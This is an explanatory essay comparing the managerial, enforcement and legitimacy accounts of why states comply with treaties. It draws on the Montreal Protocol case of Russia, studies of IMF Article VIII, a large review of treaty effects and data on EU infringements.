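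Russia said that it had met its obligations through 1995, but admitted that this was because its economy had collapsed, not because of its policies. It argued that the Soviet Union had made the original promise and that the Soviet collapse was beyond Russia's control. It also complained that it was unfair that, as an industrialised country, it had to pay into a fund for developing countries and could not draw on it, even though by some measures it was poorer than Brazil, which could. Werksman finds some merit in this complaint, but notes that Russia was also trying to join the OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries.

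In December 1995 the members refused to extend the deadline but accepted that Russia would phase out the chemicals gradually. They recommended aid and asked for annual progress reports. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, payments would depend on Russia settling any problems with the committee.

The members also restricted Russia's exports. Russia could sell the chemicals to industrialised members within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided it prevented their resale elsewhere. Smuggling made this condition important. The Worldwatch Institute reported that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled everything the EU could legally produce that year. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia for customers, also wanted to stop its sales to the developing world. The final text left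 it unclear whether those sales were still allowed.

Russia objected to the trade limits and demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that, by established practice, a single objection did not prevent consensus. The members then adopted the decision.

### Paying the factories to close

Most of the aid came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that is separate from the Protocol. It released the money in three stages and approved the second on condition that Russia answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), the fund spent about $52 million, mostly to help aerosol manufacturers, refrigeration equipment manufacturers and other users switch to different chemicals. The companies contributed another $24 million. The fund also gave Ukraine $23 million and Belarus $7 million.

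Cheap Russian CFCs gave manufacturers little reason to switch, so in October 1998 Russia and donors agreed to pay seven producers to close their CFC and halon plants. (Halons are ozone-destroying chemicals used in firefighting.) This cost about $26 million, including nearly $8 million from the Global Environment Facility (GEF). The head of the UN Environment Programme said the closures would eliminate half the world's capacity to make these chemicals, as edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reported.

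The table gives Russian production in tonnes weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. The figures for 1992 and for 1998 to 2000 come from the World Bank. The 1996 figure, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, covers only CFCs.

| Year | Production | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 74,513 | Russia accepted stricter obligations. |
| 1996 | 16,770 | The deadline passed, and the GEF approved its project. |
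| 1998 | 14,196 | Donors agreed to pay for closing the plants. |
| 1999 | 18,778 | Russia missed its interim targets. |
| 2000 | 28,975 | Russia missed its targets again, then stopped making CFCs on 20 December. |
| 2001 | 0 | Russia reported a complete phase-out. |

Russian production fell by 81 percent between 1992 and 1998, before any factory received money to close. The economic slump probably explains most of that fall. Production then doubled in two years, perhaps because customers were stockpiling before the closure. The factories could still make 140,000 tonnes a year, so an economic recovery could have brought the problem back had they stayed open. By mid-2001 they had permanently closed that capacity. Russia had been refused a grace period of up to five years, and it ended production almost exactly five years after the treaty deadline.

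### Does the case fit the model?

The managerial diagnosis fits this case well, because Russia reported its own problem and plainly lacked the money and time to convert its industry by 1996. The other members responded mainly with aid, reports and discussion. Their 1998 decision shows what an acceptable level of compliance means in practice. They agreed to keep treating Russia like a "Party in good standing" if it followed its phase-out schedule, although it was still violating the treaty.

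But the members also put pressure on Russia. They restricted its exports, made its aid conditional, and warned in 1998 that they would consider trade measures if it missed its targets. Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty, but the Protocol bans members from trading in these chemicals with non-members. Supporters of the model could call this management, since Chayes and Chayes allow for political pressure and, in extreme cases, coercion. If so, the case cannot count against the model. Either way, it does not support the stronger claim that help and persuasion alone would have been enough.

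The threat of trade measures probably mattered less than the aid. When Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, the members took no such measures. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, they noted the failure, welcomed the end of CFC production and recommended that Russia continue to receive international help. By Hurd's test, coercion leaves a state worse off than it was before the threat. The export limits meet that description, but an offer of conditional aid does not. Russia therefore complied largely in return for aid, which makes its compliance voluntary but is little evidence of whether it felt obliged.

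Aid may not have been necessary to end the use of these chemicals. The Protocol's technical experts thought that doing nothing might have sped up the phase-out by bankrupting the companies that used them, with the loss of thousands of jobs across the region. The aid served partly to make the phase-out less painful.

The World Bank reports that the Russian government's interest faded after about 2001, and that delays by the responsible ministry were the main reason about $7.7 million in aid went unspent. The phase-out still lasted because the factories had closed, much as separate ballast tanks kept oil out of the sea regardless of what a captain wanted.

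The procedure also depends on someone reporting the violation. Russia had a reason to come forward because it needed help. But in 2018 scientists using air samples reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one type of CFC, years after all production should have ended. Government reports had not revealed the rise, and later research traced much of it to eastern China. *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025), by the environmental campaign group EIA, recounts that the discovery led the Protocol's members to look for gaps in their procedure.

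### A hearing before the judgment

The procedure had two elements of fairness. Russia could explain itself before the members judged it, and it helped design the remedy. The members measured its progress largely against a phase-out schedule that Russia had submitted. The experiments on voting suggest that people cooperate more with a rule they helped choose, although Russia was negotiating a plan, not voting as an equal member of a group.

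Russia still thought the outcome unfair and said that the members should have tried aid and cautions before restricting its trade. It also had some reason to doubt their impartiality, since commercial rivals had pressed for wider restrictions and the committee's members represented governments. The others were more accommodating about money. Russia owed more than $54 million to the fund for developing countries, but they informally set the debt aside while dealing with its violation.

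After the 1995 decision, Russia reserved the right to reconsider its policy toward the Protocol, but by July 1996 it had begun limiting its exports, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*. The hearing may have made the limits easier to accept, though Russia also had millions of dollars in aid at stake. Belarus and Ukraine had the same kind of hearing and agreed to stop exporting without a similar protest. Neither made the chemicals, so they had much less to lose.

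## The enforcement model of compliance

In 1996 Downs and colleagues accepted Chayes and Chayes's observation that states comply with most of their treaties even though punishment is rare, but they denied that this makes punishment unnecessary. They argued that most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A state gains almost nothing by cheating on such a treaty, so the other members have no need to threaten it. Downs and colleagues expected treaties that demand real sacrifices to need much stronger enforcement.

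They illustrate the mistake with a story about a school board member who wants to show that cuts to music programmes did no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now hold 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra with little rehearsal time can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't judge the effect of rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the music.

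Governments also choose which agreements to pursue, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. A high compliance rate could mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or that they promise only what they can easily do. Because of this selection effect, researchers cannot tell from the rate alone which explanation is right.

### Depth of cooperation

Compliance rates are hard to interpret without a measure of how difficult compliance is. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a treaty caps tariffs at 30 percent. For a country that would otherwise have charged 40 percent, the treaty has a depth of 10 percentage points. For a country that would have charged 30 percent anyway, it has no depth, so that country's perfect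 compliance doesn't show that the treaty changed its behavior.

Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

Cold War arms control provides their clearest examples of shallow treaties. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. Both could add submarine missiles and improve their existing weapons. The 1979 SALT II treaty required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

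Later arms treaties are harder to dismiss. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent, though it had no provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. They say nobody would measure NATO's influence by comparing Germany's conduct during and after the Second World War. Their argument is reasonable for START but less convincing for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, since the Soviet Union lasted another four years.

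Downs and colleagues also challenge the favourite example of the managerial model's supporters, the Montreal Protocol. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it, and Downs and colleagues cite an economic study which concluded that the treaty merely codified cuts polluters were already willing to make. That may be true of the original promise to halve CFC use, but not of the later phase-out, which Russia completed only with foreign aid. The members adopted the phase-out and their non-compliance procedure in the same year, as the enforcement model would predict.

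### How much cooperation can punishment support?

Downs and colleagues use a simulation to show why deeper treaties should need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff when they have no treaty. Each government wants the other's tariff to be low but has domestic political reasons to keep its own high. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. The discount factor is 0.95, so each government values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now.

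A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Longer punishments support larger cuts, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent, because beyond that each country would gain more by cheating once than it would lose from the collapse of the treaty.

This limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. The formula in the appendix implies that, for small cuts, doubling the cut roughly doubles each country's gain from the treaty but quadruples its gain from cheating.

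The 37.19 percent figure depends on the preferences that Downs and colleagues assumed, so it does not predict how far real countries can cut tariffs. Rich countries have cut their average tariffs by a much larger proportion since 1947. The simulation supports only the general claim that deeper treaties need more punishment, and only when states can gain by cheating. A treaty that just sets a common procedure for international bank transfers needs no enforcement at any depth, because nobody benefits from ignoring it.

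In this model, a punishment must harm the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it. The punishment does not have to match the harm to the victim or treat offenders proportionately. Downs and colleagues write that "fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive". But the Lockerbie sanctions suggest that governments may stop applying a penalty they think is unfair.

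### A simple condition for compliance

A simpler calculation, separate from the tariff simulation, shows how the elements of enforcement fit together and where legitimacy might come in. Suppose that a state gains G by cheating once. From the next period, the other members punish it for T periods, and each period of punishment costs it L. The state multiplies the next period's cost by d, the cost after that by d², and so on. The total cost of the punishment is therefore L(d + d² + … + dᵀ), and the state complies when

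G ≤ L × d(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d).

In the table, L is 1 and d is 0.95. The last column adds a loss, m, of 0.2 that the state suffers whenever it breaks a rule it considers legitimate, even if nobody punishes it. The state then compares the punishment with G − m instead of G, so the largest gain it will forgo rises by m.

| Periods of punishment | Largest gain the state will forgo | Largest gain if m = 0.2 |
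|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 7.62 | 7.82 |
| 20 | 12.19 | 12.39 |
| Endless | 19.00 | 19.20 |

With two periods of punishment, legitimacy changes a state's decision only when the gain from cheating is between 1.85 and 2.05. A state that could gain 1.5 complies whether or not it thinks the rule is legitimate, and a state that could gain 3 cheats either way.

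Patience matters much more. If a government cares only half as much about the next period as about this one, perhaps because it expects to lose an election, d is 0.5. Even endless punishment then deters only violations that bring gains of up to 1, compared with 19 for the patient government.

Legitimacy can still matter. The calculation doesn't fix the size of m, which would be very large for a state that had absorbed a rule as fully as Hurd describes. If nobody will punish a violation, only m restrains the state, and it can be enough for a shallow treaty. Cases near the limit may also be common, because negotiators who want the benefits of cooperation have a reason to make a treaty as deep as its enforcement allows.

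Legitimacy can also affect the punishment. If half the members refused to apply a penalty because they thought it unfair, L might fall from 1 to 0.5. Two periods of punishment would then deter only gains of up to 0.93. This is a much bigger change than an m of 0.2 produces.

### Do deeper treaties have stronger penalties?

If the enforcement model is right, states should attach stronger penalties to treaties that demand more of them. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a test of this on 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through national law. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74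 between the two scores.

This is good evidence that penalties and depth go together, but weaker evidence that deep treaties need penalties. The depth score measured how much states' behaviour had changed since an agreement was first signed, whatever the reason. States may also accept strong penalties most readily when they already intend to comply. Downs recognises that a clean test would compare deep treaties that differed only in enforcement, and that states write too few deep treaties without penalties to allow this.

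Enforcement of world trade law also became stricter as its obligations became deeper. Under the 1947 trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, adopts rulings unless every member rejects them. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the new organisation's deeper obligations without this change. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 too few have remained to hear cases, so a government that loses can stall a ruling by appealing. This could be a test of the theory, because enforcement weakened while the obligations stayed just as deep.

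The managerial school points out that states rarely use the penalties they have. Downs replies that this proves nothing, because if a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. States also settle most disputes by talking, but he argues that they may do so only because a formal case would follow if the talks failed. Both answers are correct, but they also mean that the rarity of punishment cannot support the enforcement model.

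### Why states break treaties

Downs and colleagues also dispute the managerial account of why violations happen. Their most detailed case is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 percent larger than announced, though both countries had the capacity to build smaller ships.

Some of their other naval examples are less convincing. They cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. They also point to two American aircraft carriers that weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The United States justified the excess by citing a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. It was debatable whether the clause covered new carriers, so the managerial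 explanation, that noncompliance results from ambiguous treaty terms, fits this case at least as well.

Trade disputes are better evidence for deliberate violation. European subsidies for oilseed producers, American limits on sugar imports and Japanese limits on beef and citrus all clearly resulted from pressure by domestic producers. Downs and colleagues argue that governments kept the penalties weak on purpose. Leaders wanted penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that they could protect an industry when the political rewards were unusually large.

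Downs adds that ambiguity and weak capacity can be choices. Negotiators may leave a clause vague on purpose, and a government decides how much money and attention to give its inspectors. If states get help whenever they fall short, others may conclude that compliance is not urgent. The aid Russia received under the Montreal Protocol may have had that effect, but threats could not have provided the money its bankrupt industry needed to convert on time.

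The enforcement model offers a different explanation for the success of separate ballast tanks on oil tankers. Downs and colleagues point out that port officials could check for the tanks and could also detain a ship or bar it from port if it lacked the required certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines for discharging oil, which gave owners a reason to care about inspection.

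### What did the IMF treaty change?

Researchers have tested the selection effect most thoroughly on Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and other current transactions. The IMF does not directly reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing, and a country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance.

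In the data for 1967 to 1997 used in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005), countries that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for the others. Beth Simmons, the political scientist who assembled the data, found in a 2000 analysis that acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points, after adjusting for measurable differences between the countries, such as economic growth and use of IMF credit. She argued that governments accepted the article to reassure markets, and then complied because breaking their word would have damaged their reputation.

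Von Stein noticed that much of the change came before countries accepted the article. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the last four years before acceptance. The IMF helped produce this pattern, because it usually urged members to accept the article only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Governments also differed in ways that nobody could measure directly, such as their commitment to open markets.

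She therefore used a statistical model that estimates how much such hidden differences affect both the decision to sign and later behaviour. In this model, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She attributed 31 to 95 percent of the effect in the standard model to selection. On her reading, the article mainly screened out countries that were unlikely to comply.

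Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise has good reason to make sure it can comply before signing, so some of the change before signing may be an effect of the treaty. They also found that von Stein had changed several parts of the analysis at once. When they kept her other changes but removed the correction for hidden differences, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the gap between her result and the original one.

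They then compared 42 to 47 signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies, trade policies and past restrictions. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1. But this method cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the two groups.

In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) revisited the dispute with a model that allows for hidden differences but makes fewer assumptions about their statistical form. They concluded that both sides were partly right.

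| Study | Treatment of selection | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 2000 | Allows for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Also models hidden differences | 13 points in the first year after restrictions end, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches signatories with similar non-signatories | 24.2 points in the year after signing |
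| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden differences with fewer assumptions | 5.9 points on average for signatories |

These figures are not exactly comparable, since some describe a single year and the last is an average. Braumoeller and colleagues' estimate is the lowest but also the most durable, with the effect staying between 5 and 10 points for a decade after signing. They estimated that signing would have changed non-signatories' behaviour more, by 10.5 points, which suggests that the countries that signed had the least to change. But correcting for hidden differences barely altered the result for signatories, which was 5.7 points without the correction. Selection clearly shaped who joined, but it probably does not explain most of the disagreement about the treaty's effect.

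For most signatories, Article VIII was a shallow commitment, as Downs and colleagues would expect. A small, lasting effect without formal penalties is harder for them to explain, unless they count market reactions as punishment. The effect could also reflect a sense of obligation, but none of these studies measured whether governments thought the article legitimate or fair.

### Evidence from many treaties

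In 2022, a team led by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman published a much broader review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases, examined 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The main statistical analysis used the 82 higher-quality studies.

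*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. In these treaties, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, were the only design feature that seemed likely to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

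The result for transparency is a problem for the managerial model, which relies heavily on transparency. It also fits Downs and colleagues' interpretation of the tanker case, in which inspection worked because a penalty followed. But the review does not prove that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work. States choose which treaties to enforce, and they may choose the ones they already expect to keep. Trade treaties may also succeed because importers and exporters profit from trade and press their governments to comply.

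The measurements are another reason for caution. To compare results as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted them into Z-statistics, which get larger with the size of a study as well as the size of an effect. They are therefore better at showing whether treaties had an effect than how large it was. The definition of enforcement also matters, because the team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" with fines and legal penalties. If public criticism counts as enforcement, a good result for enforcement is partly evidence for the social pressure that Chayes and Chayes recommend.

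One finding in the review fits theories of legitimacy better than the enforcement model. Studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal process that follows. Von Stein's work suggests another explanation, since governments may sign when they have already begun to change.

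The argument over penalties has continued since the World Health Organization adopted its pandemic agreement in May 2025. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025), a commentary on the agreement, argues that various mechanisms have secured compliance even with "soft" international law. It favours combining self-reporting with independent review, and notes that governments can manipulate their own reports. Hoffman's team found no clear benefit from oversight and transparency, so a health treaty that relies on them would be a useful test of that finding.

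### Is depth too hard to measure?

The strength of the enforcement model depends on whether anyone can tell a deep treaty from a shallow one, which defenders of the managerial model can reasonably doubt. The Montreal Protocol, for example, required an enormous change from Russia's 1992 production levels, but over the next few years it required far less change from what Russia's collapsing economy would have produced anyway. A researcher could therefore classify the same treaty as deep or shallow by choosing a different baseline.

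This flexibility can protect the theory from contrary evidence. If states comply with a demanding treaty that has no penalties, a supporter can say that the treaty was shallow after all, as Downs and colleagues do with START, or point to a hidden penalty. Downs counts anything that offsets the gain from cheating as punishment, including a withheld loan, a stalled negotiation on another subject or a damaged reputation. He admits that the theory is difficult to test because so many strategies are consistent with it. To test it, researchers would have to score depth and penalties before looking at compliance, as with Franck's four properties.

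### When punishment damages cooperation

Chayes and Chayes warn that a state that punishes a minor violation may start a long exchange of retaliation, and may lose a partner whose support it will need later. Downs accepts part of this. States often can't tell whether a violation has happened, especially in arms control and trade, so they sometimes punish a state that has done nothing wrong. That state may then retaliate against what it sees as an unprovoked attack.

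The harshest threats are the most vulnerable to such mistakes. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm each year, and any alarm ends cooperation for good, the treaty has a slightly better than even chance of collapsing within fourteen years, even if nobody ever cheats. Endless punishment deters the most cheating in the table above, but the table assumes everyone sees violations clearly.

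Downs proposes requiring stronger evidence before punishing anyone and making the penalty larger. He concedes that this is politically difficult, because leaders who wait for better evidence appear to ignore violations. A formal procedure for settling disputes can help by establishing the facts and coordinating the response. It would also provide the impartial hearing that Franck and Tyler value, although Downs recommends it for efficiency rather than fairness.

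Some scholars go further and argue that penalties hinder treaties from the start. They want treaties to begin with many members and modest obligations, so that governments can learn from each other and gradually come to want stronger commitments. In their view, threats would keep states out and turn discussion into confrontation. Brunnée and Toope, for instance, have recommended softer methods to build confidence and encourage more states to take part.

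Downs compared 14 environmental agreements designed in this way with seven that started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical strict agreement changed behaviour more, even after he allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the soft ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements also increased their membership by an average of 308 percent, so penalties did not keep other states away for long. This is useful evidence against the claim that enforcement always stunts cooperation, but the sample of strict agreements is very small, and their first members were already willing to accept strict rules. The average growth rate can also be high because a treaty starts with only a handful of members.

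### Combining help with penalties

The European Union uses both approaches. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) argues that they work best together and describes the EU's system as a ladder. On the lower rungs, the EU tries to prevent violations by paying poorer regions to adjust, publishing guidance on unclear rules and giving new members extra time. Spain and Portugal, for example, got a transition period before they had to take full part in the internal market.

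If a state still does not comply, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, investigates and negotiates with it. The Commission can then take the state to the European Court of Justice, and the final step is a financial penalty. The court imposed its first in July 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay 20,000 euros a day for failing to obey a 1992 judgment about a waste dump in Crete. Individuals and companies can also enforce their EU rights in national courts, so the system does not rely on the Commission to find every violation.

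Tallberg found that EU members broke rules both because compliance was costly and because their administrations or legislatures could not keep up. This is a good argument for combining assistance with penalties, since aid does little to stop a government that profits from cheating, and fining a government that lacks trained staff does little to help it comply. Officials also don't need to know in advance which problem a government has, because they can offer help first and escalate toward penalties if the state does not use it. Tallberg judges the EU system extremely effective against the violations it detects, most of which prove temporary.

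He also finds support for the combination in international agreements on trade, the environment and human rights. But the EU is unusual because its members depend on each other for much of their trade and have given independent institutions powers that most treaties do not provide. Its success therefore cannot show how well the same ladder would work where a state could more easily leave.

Who enforces the rules seems to matter too. EU members can take each other to court over violations but almost never do. Tallberg says this is because suing is costly and diplomatically awkward, it risks retaliation, and states find a case more acceptable when a neutral institution brings it. In this system, an impartial procedure makes penalties easier to use.

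## Evidence from states' compliance records

The European Commission has recorded thousands of violations of EU law since 1978, so the EU is a natural place to check whether governments obey rules they think are fair. Besides these records, a researcher needs to know how fair the governments thought the rules were and what else might explain their conduct.

### What a good test needs

As with Franck's four properties, researchers have to measure fairness separately from compliance. They could survey officials before a rule takes effect, or code features of the procedure, such as which states had a vote. Perceived fairness must also vary between states or between rules, because otherwise researchers can't test whether compliance varies with it.

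Governments' interests are harder to control for. Suppose two governments negotiate a product safety rule. One gets its own national standard adopted and has little to change, while the other has to rewrite its laws. The first will probably call the talks fair, and the second may not. If the first then complies and the second doesn't, perceived fairness will seem to have increased compliance even if it had no effect. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to compare governments that would find it about equally hard to comply but had different experiences of the procedure.

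Governments also differ in their capacity to comply. In 1991 the EU required its members to collect and treat their towns' waste water by the end of 2000. *Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) reports that two-thirds of Spain's treatment plants fell short of the new standard. Spain planned to spend about €10.8 billion on them, five times what it had invested between 1985 and 1993. Almost two decades later, eighty Italian urban areas still had no adequate system. These facts don't show whether either government thought the directive was fair.

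Studies of states' records have to measure compliance itself. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes compliance from implementation, since a government can pass the law that a treaty requires and then ignore it. She also separates obeying a standing rule from obeying a court's ruling about that rule. Compliance with rulings is easier to count, because each ruling specifies who must do what. But governments that are willing to make concessions are more likely to go to court, which creates a selection effect in the count.

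### Infringements of EU law

When the European Commission thinks a member state has broken EU law, it sends the government a letter. If that doesn't resolve the matter, it issues a "reasoned opinion", the first official stage of legal action. In *Obstinate and Inefficient*, Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) used more than 6,300 violations to test three explanations for why some members break EU law more often than others: enforcement, management and legitimacy.

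They found that a combination of power and administrative capacity explained the pattern best. Powerful states broke the most rules, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies broke the fewest. The UK had about as much power as Italy but complied much better, which they attribute to its more efficient bureaucracy. Legitimacy explained compliance poorly in this line of research. In a 2021 review, Börzel reports that public support for the EU, respect for the rule of law and length of membership had no consistent effect on compliance.

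Her book extends the data to more than 13,300 violations. In 2000 she had noticed that the totals in the Commission's annual reports did not match the cases listed in their annexes. When she proposed to publish her own count, officials offered her a copy of the Commission's internal data if she would use that instead.

The book's main analysis covers the EU's fifteen older members from 1979 to 2012. It measures hostility to the EU by the share of people who told the EU's opinion survey, Eurobarometer, that their country's membership was "a bad thing". Countries with more hostile publics broke fewer rules, the opposite of what we would expect if legitimacy drew states toward compliance. The estimates imply that a country received about 18 percent fewer reasoned opinions when that share was ten percentage points higher, after allowing for its voting power, the quality of its bureaucracy, its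 trade with other members and several other differences.

Börzel explains this by how governments negotiate EU laws. A Danish minister can tell other governments that voters at home will never accept a demanding directive, and may get a less demanding one. An Italian minister, whose voters like the EU, cannot make that threat. Denmark then complies more easily because it has less to change. On this account, a public hostile to the EU improves compliance by changing the rule, even if nobody feels more or less obliged to obey.

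That explanation is plausible, but the analysis infers the bargaining from the pattern of violations and does not observe any minister making such a threat. The 440 yearly observations come from only fifteen countries, and the model mostly compares those countries with each other. Any lasting difference between countries such as Denmark and Italy that the model leaves out could therefore produce the same result. An obvious candidate is respect for the rule of law, which Börzel could not include because no data covered every member over thirty years. The Nordic countries have both a strong respect for law and efficient bureaucracies, which makes the two hard to separate.

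The opinion measure also matches Franck's theory only loosely. A Dane may want to leave the EU and still think it makes its directives properly, while an Italian may welcome EU membership as a cure for bad government in Rome without knowing how directives are made. Eurobarometer also surveys the public, not the officials who carry out the directives. The result is good evidence that a popular institution does not automatically get more compliance, but much weaker evidence about whether fair procedure increases it.

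Changes over time don't support the legitimacy explanation either. Infringements have declined since the mid-1990s, even as enthusiasm for European integration waned. Börzel argues that infringements fell largely because more laws now amend existing rules, which requires fewer domestic changes than a new rule does.

### Does a say in the rule help?

The EU's records contain some evidence about voice, which is closer to what Franck and Tyler mean by fairness. On many subjects, a state that votes against a directive must, like the outvoted students at Brown, still carry it out if enough other members support it. If losing a vote weakened a government's willingness to obey, states should break the laws they opposed more often than the laws they supported. According to Börzel, some studies have found that they do, some have found the opposite, and others have found no clear difference. Votes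 are a poor measure of grievance, though, because a government may vote against a law to please its own voters, or vote for a law it dislikes in exchange for something else.

Countries with powerful regions had fewer infringements, even though they have more places where a directive can be held up. Börzel suggests that this is because the regions take part in the negotiations. In federal states such as Germany, they help decide the national position and can join the negotiations themselves when a law affects their own powers. This fits the idea that people accept rules they helped to make. But a region that helped write a law is also likely to get one that suits it, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

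National parliaments show the opposite pattern. Infringements were more common in countries whose parliaments had to approve more of the measures that put EU directives into national law. The timing of the vote may explain this, because by then a parliament can delay or dilute a directive but can no longer change the EU text.

The records of the Central and Eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 are evidence against the theory that a say in making rules is important for compliance. As candidates, these countries had to adopt about 15,000 EU laws, filling some 80,000 pages, without a vote on any of them. Yet they received fewer reasoned opinions than most older members, and in 2005 the Commission praised them for putting internal market directives into national law faster than the others.

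Several possible explanations for this are compatible with the idea that states comply more when they have a say in making the rules. The Commission gave the new members a grace period before it began to pursue them systematically. They also had to satisfy the EU before joining that they were adopting its laws, so the required legislation was largely in place when they became members. Most had also approved membership in a referendum, which gave them a say in whether to accept the rules, though not in their contents.

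Some researchers suspected that the new EU members' laws existed only on paper. One study of social policy, including equal treatment of men and women at work, called these countries a "world of dead letters" because their governments copied EU directives into national law and then did little to apply them. A later comparison of 24 directives in four policy areas found that such gaps were no more common in the new members than in the old ones, except in social policy. The new members' good compliance record is therefore probably real, at least in part, and it shows that states can comply quite well with rules that others wrote.

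### Violations that the records miss

The infringement data has a gap in the cases where legitimacy might matter most. In an ordinary case, a government accepts the law and argues about what it covers. During the crises over the euro, migration and the rule of law, some governments went further and objected to the EU's legitimacy itself. As Börzel describes it, Italy, Greece, Hungary and Poland denied that the EU had the authority to interfere with how they spent their taxpayers' money, controlled their borders or organised their political institutions.

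The records exclude monetary policy and the EU's fundamental values, where member governments control most of the monitoring and punishment. A study of reasoned opinions therefore covers mostly disputes in which nobody questions the EU's right to legislate. Legitimacy may have little effect on compliance in these disputes because nearly every government already accepts the system, and the small differences in acceptance don't change behavior much.

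The opposite problem, that powerful states might deter the Commission from pursuing them, seems less serious. If they did, they should have fewer recorded violations than weaker states, but they have more. They also hold out longer. Italy, France and Germany often let their cases go to the European Court of Justice, while Portugal and Denmark usually give way early in the proceedings.

### Similar rules in Germany, Europe and the world

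In *Law and Governance in Postnational Europe* (2005), the political scientist Michael Zürn, the lawyer Christian Joerges and their colleagues compared rules at three levels of government, Germany, the EU and the World Trade Organization. The rules covered state subsidies, food safety, and payments from richer regions to poorer ones. Comparing rules on the same subject removes some of the differences in what governments stand to gain by cheating.

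They found that compliance with European rules could be at least as good as with comparable German ones, although the EU has no police force to impose its decisions on a government. This is useful evidence against the view that law works only when a state enforces it. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the national, European and global levels differ in many ways at once. The EU has a busier court than the World Trade Organization, more money to distribute, and members that depend on each other for more things.

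Two disputes over beef show how hard it is to separate legitimacy from other reasons for compliance. France kept its ban on British beef after the EU lifted its own in 1999, but gave way in 2002, after the European Court of Justice ruled against it and the Commission asked for daily fines. The EU lost a World Trade Organization case in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, but kept the ban and endured American and Canadian retaliation. France may have accepted the European court's authority more fully than the EU accepted the trade body's. But European consumers also strongly opposed hormones in meat, and retaliation was easier for the EU to bear than their opposition would have been.

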